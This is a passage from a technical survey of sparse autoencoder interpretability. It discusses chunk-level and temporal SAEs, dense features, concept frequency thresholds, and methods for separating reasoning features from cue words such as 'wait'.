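- 0: no reusable rule covers at least six of the texts
- 1: a surface rule alone explains at least eight
- 2: a coherent concept is the best explanation for at least six

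A feature passes as high-level only if it gets a 2 and the judge also finds that no surface rule would explain the whole pattern. Related words may still appear in the texts. The rubric counts named entities as surface rules, so it works better for broad concepts than for particular things. The Golden Gate Bridge feature could fail, for example, because its ten strongest texts would probably all name the bridge.

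### Training on passages instead of tokens

*Beyond Token Scale*, from September 2026, used this rubric to test whether SAEs learn more high-level features when they encode whole passages. A chunk is a run of 32 to 512 tokens, and the SAE receives the average of its activation vectors. The researchers took pairs of neighboring chunks from the same document and ran each through the model separately, so that no information could pass between them. They then trained SAEs with three different targets:

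- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk's own average.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighboring chunk.
- Joint-Chunk does both with one set of activations. Its own chunk gets four times the weight of the neighbor, and only the first half of the dictionary helps predict the neighbor.

Averaging probably makes punctuation less useful to encode. Most long chunks have a similar proportion of commas, so the fixed vector that the decoder always adds can account for them. The topic varies more between chunks and affects the vectors at many tokens. Predicting the neighboring chunk should favor the topic even more, because a particular phrase in one chunk is little help in predicting the next.

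The researchers compared these SAEs with a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, both of which encode individual tokens. All of them used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, 65,536 features, an average of 128 active features and the same billion tokens of text. The judge rated 1,000 random features from each dictionary and passed 17.2 percent of the BatchTopK features as high-level, compared with 34.8 percent of the Mean-Chunk features. With samples of this size, chance could explain a gap of only about four points. About two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed. A feature can also fail because the judge finds no consistent rule, so the BatchTopK features that failed are not all surface-form features.

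The study also tested individual features on five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. A language model wrote 500 passages of each kind. For each SAE, the researchers chose one feature per kind and set its threshold so that it was active in at most 5 percent of 208 ordinary documents. The language model then rewrote 100 held-out passages of each kind in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed its cue words. Such a passage might describe finding a road closed and taking another without using the word "wait". The other kept some of the cue words but removed the reasoning.

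With the cue words gone, Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66 percent of the backtracking passages, while the features from the BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs each detected under 5 percent. However, the test favored the chunk-level SAEs. The researchers removed the words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, but kept those words in the passages without reasoning. They didn't do the same for words that might activate the chunk-level features. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest average recall across the five kinds of reasoning.

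The way the researchers combined activations also mattered. When they averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, its feature's detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its false-positive rate on passages with cue words but no backtracking fell by 24 points.

A summary score averages how often a feature activates on reasoning without cue words and how often it stays inactive on cue words without reasoning. A feature that never activates would score 50 percent, the average of 0 on the first measure and 100 on the second. BatchTopK scored 46.6 percent and Temporal 25.9 percent, so their features responded more to the words than to the reasoning. Three versions of Joint-Chunk with other weights scored between 59.2 and 64.0 percent, which is better but far from reliable.

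A retrieval test gave further evidence that chunk-level features respond to a passage's subject even when the wording changes. The task was to match a passage to another from the same document, among 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the Temporal SAE.

The main drawback of encoding chunks is that each feature has one activation for the whole passage, which doesn't show where the concept appears. A brief mention can also disappear in the average, as in the earlier pooling example. Because the SAE reconstructs an average instead of the vector at each token, researchers can't test it in the usual way, by feeding its reconstructions back into the model.

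### Keeping tokens but linking them

Temporal SAEs encode every token, but training encourages some features to stay consistent from one token to the next. Before training, the researcher designates a group of features as high-level, typically a fifth of the dictionary. An extra loss pushes this group's activations at each token to be more similar to those at the previous token than to those at other tokens in the batch. A feature that turns on at a comma and off at the next word would increase this loss, so training tends to place it among the other features.

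*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates the result with two-dimensional maps of features from the small model Pythia-160M on exam questions. The high-level features mostly reflect meaning and context, while the low-level features, like those of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, mostly reflect syntax. However, the Temporal SAE did not have more high-level features overall in the *Beyond Token Scale* census, where only 16.8 percent of its features passed.

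Persistent SAEs let training decide how long each feature should last. Each feature has a state hₜ that carries over from one token to the next:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ.

Here aₜ is the feature's activation on the current token, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 learned for each feature (unrelated to the λ in the L1 penalty). The decoder reconstructs the vector from the states instead of the activations. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one token and then stays off. With λ = 0.5, its state starts at 5 and falls below 0.1 after six tokens. With λ = 0.98, its state starts at 0.2 but is still about 0.1 after 34 tokens, so repeated activations add up.

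Training gives a feature a high λ only if its past activations help reconstruct later vectors. Luo and colleagues found that most features were fast, with a low λ, and often responded to letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns. A few were slow and tended to follow broad subjects. On text that switched between exam subjects, a simple classifier using the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features chosen with the subject labels.

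Their measurements on Gemma 2 2B show some of the drawbacks of each change. The label score measures how well a written description predicts a feature's activations.

| SAE | Variance explained | Features in use | Label score, high-level or slow | Label score, low-level or fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 92% | 0.87 (all features) | 0.87 (all features) |
| Temporal | 70% | 75% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
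| Persistent | 73% | 91% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The Temporal SAE left a quarter of its dictionary unused, and the researcher has to guess the right size for the high-level group. The Persistent SAE reconstructed as well as BatchTopK, but its slow features were harder to describe, which is a drawback for anyone looking for a concept. Its states are also less sparse than its activations, because features that have turned off still contribute to the reconstruction. Because a state fades gradually, a feature can still seem to indicate a subject after the text has changed to another.

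The word-class check can also be misleading for slow features. They were active on punctuation and conjunctions more often than the frequency of those classes would predict, while fast features were active disproportionately on nouns. Someone who looks only at this ratio could dismiss a slow feature as a punctuation feature when it actually follows the topic of the text.

### Meaning stored at punctuation marks

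A feature that is active at a comma can carry meaning, because attention can move a summary of the preceding clause to the comma. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found this in Pythia-2.8B. They used short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both get an invitation. The model had to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous.

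The researchers replaced activations at chosen positions with those from a copy of the story with the preferences reversed. They kept the model's attention patterns fixed, so it read from the same positions as before. Replacing the activations at just the two commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 37 percent, about as much as replacing those at the phrases before the commas, which reduced it by 38 percent. Replacing both reduced it by 75 percent.

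Punctuation mattered more when the answer depended on text further back. In stories with full stops after the preferences, replacing the activations at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the preference phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, the ratio rose to 1.15.

The effect also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that the model classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, regardless of where the commas fell. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent, nearly half the full drop. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 percent.

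Later work supports the idea, but only for some models. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that deleting articles, commas and other seemingly minor tokens lowers scores on tests of knowledge and of reasoning over long texts. This is weaker evidence that these tokens hold summaries, since deleting words also changes what the model reads.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested three models they had trained to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, the activations at full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for correct answers, since zeroing them ruined the answers and zeroing all the others did not. The same was true of only 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and no layer of a Gemma model.

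Zeroing activations gives the later layers inputs they never receive in normal use, so Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different prompt. When they did this at layer 4 of the DeepSeek model, the answers matched the other prompt about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent at most other layers. In Gemma, the replacement had almost no effect. Evidence that punctuation carries meaning in one model therefore doesn't show that it does in another.

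A comma feature and a feature for summaries stored at commas may both have all their activation on one token, so token concentration can't tell them apart. A better test is to keep the punctuation mark and change the meaning. Tigges and colleagues built their pairs of texts this way, changing a few key words but keeping the length and format the same. The table shows how two invented features might respond at the mark that ends each phrase.

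| Phrase | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| John loves parties, | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| John hates parties, | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| Mary adores dancing, | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| John loves parties – | 0.1 | 5.1 |

Feature A responds to the comma, and feature B responds to the positive sentiment. Attention can also copy a single word to the comma, so Mary's phrase checks whether feature B is only detecting "loves". The phrase with the dash keeps the meaning but changes the punctuation. If feature B had turned off there, it would have been responding to commas after positive phrases, which combine form and meaning. A real test would need many such phrases.

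### When syntax is the concept

A surface-form feature is an artifact only if the researcher was looking for something else. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to find differences in syntax as well as meaning between collections of text. By examining the training data of Tulu 3, an open chat model, they found that mathematics prompts with a particular format led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. A researcher who had discarded all features for formatting and fixed phrases could have missed this.

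A feature that is active at full stops is a good candidate for one that tracks the ends of sentences, but it needs testing. It should stay active when the topic changes, respond to question marks too, and stay off at the full stops in "Dr." and "3.5". If it ignores question marks or is active at the full stops in "Dr." and "3.5", it follows the punctuation mark rather than the end of the sentence.

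## Features that fire too often, and concepts too rare to get one

A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. A feature that is active at the ends of sentences would have a rate of about 4 percent, but some features have rates of 10, 50 or even 99 percent. Researchers often call a feature dense if its rate is above 10 percent. A dense feature can look relevant to almost any concept. There is a separate problem with concepts that rarely occur in text, which may have no feature of their own.

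### Why dense features rank high

If a feature is active on a random 10 percent of tokens, it activates at least once in 99.9 percent of 64-token texts, whatever their topic. Averaging over tokens also favors dense features, as it did the comma feature. Lists of the most active features for bridges, recipes and tax law will therefore have many features in common.

Subtracting the mean on texts without the concept removes most of this advantage, but dense features can still have a high Cohen's d. Their averages vary little from text to text, so a small difference in style can produce one. Suppose a feature's activation is always 0 or 1, and it is active on 40 percent of tokens in the bridge passages and 35 percent in the others. If tokens were independent, its mean over 64 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and d would be about 0.83, a large effect. Real activations often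 come in runs, which would lower d.

A few dense features can fill the top of a list. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that typically 0.02 to 0.04 percent of an SAE's features were active on more than 90 percent of inputs, which is 13 to 26 features in a dictionary of 65,536. In the most extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, 10 percent of the features were active that often.

### Why they looked like training noise

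In June 2024, Anthropic reported that a TopK SAE with k = 100 had dozens of features that were active on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. Lower values of k gave fewer frequent features. The number active on more than 1 percent of tokens was 261 at k = 50 and 54 at k = 20. The team considered frequent features a worrying sign at k = 100 but not a problem in sparser SAEs.

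Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that the usual sparsity rules do little to prevent dense features. A penalty on L0 depends only on the number of active features, so one feature active on 50 percent of tokens incurs the same penalty as 500 features each active on 0.1 percent. If the dense feature reduces reconstruction error more than the 500 others combined, training favors it.

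Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate p, so that each feature's cost is proportional to

p + p²/p₀,

where p₀ sets the rate at which the extra term starts to dominate. With p₀ = 0.1, the dense feature in the example costs 3.0 and the 500 others together cost about 0.5. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, this penalty largely eliminated dense features and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

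They were unsure whether this was an improvement. In all their SAEs, features that fired more often tended to be harder to interpret, but some dense features could represent something nobody had yet worked out. The penalty might also just split a dense feature into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to interpret.

A dictionary's average label score can hide the problem. Suppose 100 of 65,536 features each fire on 40 percent of tokens, and L0 is 100. These dense features make up only 0.15 percent of the dictionary, but they account for 40 of the 100 features active on an average token. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature's score by its firing rate.

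### Removing the dense directions and retraining

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense features come from SAE training or from the model's activations ("latent" is another word for a feature). They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25). They then removed the subspace spanned by the directions of that SAE's dense features from every activation vector and trained a new SAE on what was left.

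The new SAE had almost no dense features, though it should have had about as many as before if training alone produced them. As a control, the researchers removed the subspace of an equal number of features that were not dense, and the SAE trained on those vectors still had many dense features. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't remove dense features, since their number leveled off early.

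This is good evidence that the model's activations contain signals present on many tokens, but not that each dense feature corresponds to one of them. When several features are active most of the time, many sets of directions can reconstruct the same subspace, and training for sparsity does little to select one. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different dense features.

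Most dense features also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, such as whether a token is early or late in a sentence. To find these pairs, Sun and colleagues compared each feature with every other one, multiplying the cosine similarity of the two features' encoder weights by that of their directions, and kept the highest product for each feature. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.) If both similarities are −0.97, the product is 0.94. Most features with a firing rate above 30 percent scored over 0.9. According to the workshop paper, the two features in a pair are never active on the same token. A candidate feature with such a partner may therefore represent one side of a two-sided quantity rather than the presence of a concept.

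### What dense features track

Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense feature, mostly in JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They used an automatic test for each.

| Kind | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 |
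| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | Over 75% of changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder weights' length lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it raises or lowers most share a first letter |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

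At layer 25, nullspace features made up 40 percent of the dense features and alphabet features 20 percent. Across all layers, the six kinds made up less than half of the dense features, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Nullspace features can matter to the model without representing anything in the text. Gemma rescales the final activation vector to a standard length before computing the next-token scores. If the vector is long in a direction that hardly affects the scores, rescaling shrinks the rest of the vector, which brings the scores closer together and makes the model less certain. For example, halving the scores 3, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities from 84, 11 and 4 percent to 63, 23 and 14 percent. When Sun and colleagues removed one of these directions, the model became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they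 kept the rescaling factor fixed, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence. Some other nullspace features had almost no effect.

The kinds of dense features change with depth. Features for word class and for position within a sentence or paragraph are mostly in the early layers, and context-binding features are mostly in the middle. The number of dense features rises in the last two layers, where the alphabet and nullspace features appear. The dense subspace stays similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but differs between these two groups and again in the last few layers.

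Context-binding features are the most likely to mislead someone searching the middle layers for a concept. They stay active over long stretches of text and seem to follow a specific subject, but the subject changes from text to text. One feature at layer 12 appeared to follow facts about casinos in one text and healthcare in another. When a language model labeled this feature using examples from a single text, it gave specific labels, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. When the examples came from different texts, it gave vague ones, such as lists of related items.

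Sun and colleagues tested these features' effects by steering the model toward one feature or the other in a pair, then having a second language model judge which feature's examples the new text resembled more. In the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. The researchers can't rule out that these features represent something general that is hard to describe. Either way, such a feature could pass for a bridge feature if all the bridge passages came from one long travel guide. Testing it on passages from many different documents would reveal the mistake.

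### When a firing-rate limit removes the right feature

A quick way to exclude dense features is to discard every feature that fires above a fixed rate, as Ferrando and colleagues did with a 2 percent limit. Which features this removes depends on the text used to measure the rate. Suppose a feature is active on 40 percent of Thai tokens and never on other languages. In a collection divided equally among 15 languages, its firing rate is 2.7 percent, so a 2 percent limit would discard it but a 10 percent limit would keep it. Both limits would discard it if the rate were measured on Thai text alone, and both would keep it if the text were nearly all English.

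For a concept as widespread as a language, a high firing rate can be exactly what the researcher wants. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, therefore used 10 percent as a minimum. They searched SAEs for the MLP outputs of all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, using 15 languages and at least 1,000 examples of each. Their method works as follows:

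1. For each language, compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active.
2. Divide these shares by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the results q₁ to q₁₅.
3. Compute the entropy, −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + q₁₅ ln q₁₅). It is 0 if the feature is active in only one language and about 2.7 if it is equally active in all 15.
4. Keep the feature only if, in at least one language, it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of examples.
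5. Assign the feature to every language in which its rate is at least half its highest rate, and select it if that leaves only one language.

The table applies these steps to four invented features and three languages, assuming that the dense ones also meet the 98 percent requirement.

| Feature | Thai | German | English | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai text | 40% | 1% | 1% | 0.22 | Selected |
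| One Thai word | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Not frequent enough |
| German and English text | 2% | 40% | 30% | 0.79 | Shared |
| Most tokens | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 | Shared |

The feature for a single word has the lowest entropy, so ranking by entropy alone would put it above the feature for Thai text. Step 4 removes the single-word feature, and step 5 removes the feature that is active everywhere. A maximum firing rate of 10 percent, measured on these texts, would have kept the single-word feature and discarded the other three.

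The method selected 540 of about 2 million features, mostly in the middle and late layers. To check them, Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of new texts by counting which language's features were active most often. This worked almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task.

Some of the labels are less convincing. Two of the Korean features are labeled as recognizing historical and cultural concepts related to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But every selected feature is active in at least 98 percent of the examples in some language, and King Sejong can't be the subject of nearly all general Korean text. The labels are based on the 40 examples that activate each feature most strongly, so they probably describe only a small part of what these features respond to.

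A minimum firing rate can also exclude the right features. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English features are more specialized and not always dense, because English dominates the training data. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead ranks features by their mean activation in one language minus the average of their means in the others. This method needs no minimum rate, but it favors features with large activations.

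### How common a concept must be to get a feature

A concept can also be too rare to get its own feature. Templeton and colleagues tested how well their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries covered families of concepts, such as cities and chemical elements. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and had a language model label the five most active features at the last token. A person then judged whether any label specifically indicated the concept.

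Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the search checked only the five most active features and could have missed a borough's feature that ranked lower.

Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how common the concept was. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods) and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50 percent chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, meaning those that aren't dead. The dictionaries had about 1, 2.7 and 12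 million live features, so the thresholds were slightly below one occurrence per 1, 2.7 and 12 million tokens.

The researchers speculate that this is related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with N live features covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of these would have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Learning that feature also takes a lot of training text, since the concept would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their largest SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data, also notes that very rare features are difficult to learn.

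For a dictionary with 65,000 live features, a common size in the open releases, the threshold would be about one occurrence per 65,000 tokens, or roughly once in a short novel. Many individual people, places and buildings are mentioned much less often than that. This is only a rough guide, because Templeton and colleagues measured the rule on three L1 dictionaries for one model. They also trained the SAEs on text much like the model's own training data, so the results don't show whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training data or in the model's is the one that matters.

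Training an SAE on text from a single field can make that field's rare concepts more common in the data. If a medical term occurs once in 50 million tokens of general text, and only in the 1 percent that is medical, it occurs once in 500,000 tokens of medical text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on 195,000 clinical questions and answers. They report better reconstruction and more interpretable features than with broad training data, because more of the dictionary went to medical features. Such an SAE is less suitable for other subjects.

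### A theory of which features come first

The frequency threshold suggests that larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derives a version of this claim from the linear representation hypothesis. The paper assumes that a model builds every vector from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with at most K active at once. If the texts are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features.

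Real dictionaries are too small to include every atomic feature and only approximate the vectors. For these, the theory predicts that a dictionary of size m, trained with the right sparsity, recovers the most common atomic features in its training data. The guarantee covers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the share of texts in which the feature is active, the features are numbered from most to least common, and C is a constant. In other words, a feature must be common compared with the combined frequency of everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary.

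The earlier feature for "bridge in a travel guide" helps explain why. Combining the two concepts uses one dictionary entry instead of two, but a bridge in an engineering report then needs a second feature to cancel the travel guide part. Separate features for bridges and travel guides can describe both cases without that correction. Combining them is only worthwhile if the two concepts rarely occur apart or the dictionary is very small.

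The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall as 1/i² and C is 1, a dictionary of 131,072 features is guaranteed to recover only the 360 or so most common atomic features. Under Zipf's law, where the frequencies fall as 1/i, the guarantee might cover none. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theory guarantees, so the simulations matter more than the guarantee.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

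The first prediction is that many features in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. About 70 percent of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The second is that SAEs trained on different datasets share the features common in both. Between 26 and 59 percent of features matched across datasets. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. At most 15 percent of its directions matched, and usually almost none did.

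The third prediction is that a large enough dictionary recovers both a broad concept and its subtypes, even if the broad feature breaks up at intermediate sizes. Peng and colleagues tested this on word prefixes, places and species. On average, the best features for both broad and narrow categories were in the two largest dictionaries, which had 65,536 and 131,072 features.

These results support training larger dictionaries, but the researchers have not yet tested the theory on the residual stream, where most concept searches take place. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so matching features are far more alike than they would be by chance but not necessarily the same. Common features were more likely to persist across dictionary sizes, so a genuine feature for a rare concept may have no match in smaller dictionaries.

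### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no feature for a concept, rarity is one of the easiest explanations to check. A researcher can estimate how often the concept occurs in the SAE's training text and compare that frequency with 1 divided by the number of live features. If the concept is much rarer than that, the search would probably have failed whether or not the model represents it. Asking the model about the concept, as with the London boroughs, can show that the model knows about it even when the dictionary has no feature for it.

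A combination of other features in the dictionary may also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Someone searching for a single New York City feature would find neither convincing, because each is also active on many other places.

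## Separating a concept from the words that usually accompany it

A feature can follow a cue instead of the concept, even if it ranks high for the concept, has a moderate firing rate and doesn't fire on punctuation. A cue is a word or phrase that often accompanies the concept, as "wait" often accompanies backtracking. Suppose that in a contrast set, "wait" appears in every passage with backtracking and in no other passage. A perfect feature for backtracking and a perfect feature for "wait" are then active on exactly the same passages, so no statistic computed from those passages can show which of the two a feature follows. Knowing that the feature is active at the word "wait" doesn't settle it either, since a model could mark backtracking at that word, just as it can store the sentiment of a clause at a comma.

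A feature that detects a word can score higher than one that detects the concept, even when the word and the concept only partly overlap. Suppose "wait" appears in 95 percent of the passages with backtracking and 2 percent of the others. A feature that detects only the word has an AUC of (0.95 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.965. A real backtracking feature that misses 10 percent of the cases but never responds to anything else has an AUC of (0.90 + 1) / 2 = 0.95, so it ranks below the word feature.

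To tell whether a feature responds to a concept or to a word that usually accompanies it, researchers have to change the texts so that the word and the concept occur separately. *Beyond Token Scale* gives a pair of examples for backtracking and the word "wait". "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" contains backtracking without "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait" without backtracking.

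### A feature for errors in code

Templeton and colleagues separated a concept from its cues by hand for a feature in their smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. They started with a short Python function that adds two numbers but misspells a variable as "rihgt". The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onward. This could have several explanations, so they tried other texts to rule some out.

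| Possible explanation | Test | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to Python | Similar bugs in C and Scheme | Active |
| It responds to any misspelling | Misspelled words in English prose | Inactive |
| It responds only to misspellings in code | Division by zero, invalid input to a function | Active |

The researchers concluded that the feature represents a wide range of code errors. Steering supported this. When they increased the feature's activation on a correct program, Claude produced an error message that the program would not have caused. When they set the activation to a large negative value on a program with a bug, Claude predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug.

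A second feature, for functions that add numbers, passed an even cleaner test. It was active on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as addition, and inactive when the code defined it as multiplication. Because the name was the same in both cases, it can't explain the difference. The feature was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding.

The tests of the error feature used only a handful of examples, which don't show how often the feature is wrong. Templeton and colleagues also say they have not established that it covers all errors, and they suspect that many other features represent different kinds of error.

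The feature may also respond to words about failure, which appear in several of the texts that activate it most strongly, including functions named "thisFunctionCrashes" and "hahahaICrash". It can't depend entirely on such words, because the "rihgt" program has none. But they might be enough to activate it, and a correct program with a function called "reportCrash" would show whether they are. Another useful test would be a program that misspells a variable the same way everywhere, which runs without errors and so shouldn't activate a feature for errors.

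### How researchers found features for reasoning

One can run a program to find out whether it contains an error, but no such check exists for reasoning. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these are full of cue words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used this vocabulary to search for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that reasons in the same style. They used an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 19.

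To choose the vocabulary, they compared how often each word appears in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and in reference solutions to the same problems. They removed words that are common in books and selected ten of the rest. They then gave each feature a ReasonScore:

ReasonScore = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere).

Each share is the feature's mean activation on those tokens, divided by the sum of all features' mean activations there. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three after it. H is the normalized entropy of the feature's activation over the ten words. If a feature responds only near "wait", H is 0 and the feature can't get a positive score. A feature that responds equally near two of the words keeps 43 percent of its first term, and one that responds equally near all ten keeps all of it.

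Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of the features matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with ten of these. The best result was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high school competition with 30 problems, where raising one feature increased the score from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, or four more problems. Raising a feature that merely makes the model write "wait" could also prolong its reasoning, so we can't tell from steering what the feature represents.

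They also looked for the 46 features in related SAEs, counting a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the other SAE. An SAE for the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, had none of them. After further training on reasoning texts, that SAE had 4 percent of them. When the researchers used both the reasoning texts and the reasoning model, 51 to 60 percent appeared.

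This is some evidence that the features are not simple word detectors, since the base model processed the same words. But training a model to reason also trains it to write "wait" and "alternatively" at the right moments. Features that help produce those words would probably appear at the same stage as features for reasoning.

The main weakness is that Galichin and colleagues never tested the cue words separately from the concept. They selected features by their activity near the ten words, then interpreted those features using examples from reasoning texts. A feature that responds to the ten words as a group would pass both steps.

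### Inserting the cue where there is no reasoning

Ma and colleagues set out to prove such labels wrong. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text with reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays off when text without reasoning merely contains phrases that are common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
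- **Semantic invariance:** it remains stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and style but keeps the logic.

Ranking features by Cohen's d gave them up to 100 candidates that met the specificity criterion for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They tested the non-spurious correlation criterion by token injection, inserting a feature's strongest tokens into ordinary text. For each candidate, they compared 500 ordinary texts of up to 64 tokens with the same texts after insertion.

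They tried eight ways of inserting tokens. Some put three of the feature's top ten tokens at the start of the text, spread them through it or replaced random words with them. Others inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or kept a token's usual context. The version with the largest effect determined the feature's class. If the increase was statistically significant, they called the feature "token-driven" at d = 0.8 or more, "partially token-driven" at 0.5 to 0.8 and "weakly token-driven" at 0.2 to 0.5. They called the rest "context-dependent".

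The table shows some of the results for candidates from the mathematics dataset, and the average over the 14 main configurations, which cover both datasets.

| Model and layer | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
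| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Average of 14 main configurations | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |

In the main configurations, 45 to 90 percent of candidates responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. Eight further configurations, with other models and ranking scores, widen the range to 43 to 96 percent. The models differ a lot, and in the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8 percent of candidates were token-driven in the strict sense.

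Even a weak effect from injecting cues is evidence that a feature responds to them, but it doesn't show that the feature responds only to them. Testing that requires comparing the feature's activation on injected text with its activation on real reasoning. Ma and colleagues report this comparison for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. The candidate features' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning, so injection closed 94 percent of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection closed only 36 percent of the gap in medians. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the mean.

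Using the strongest of eight results inflates the classes only slightly by chance. With 500 texts in each group, chance typically moves d by about 0.06, so fewer than one in 100 unresponsive features would reach 0.2 in even one of the eight versions.

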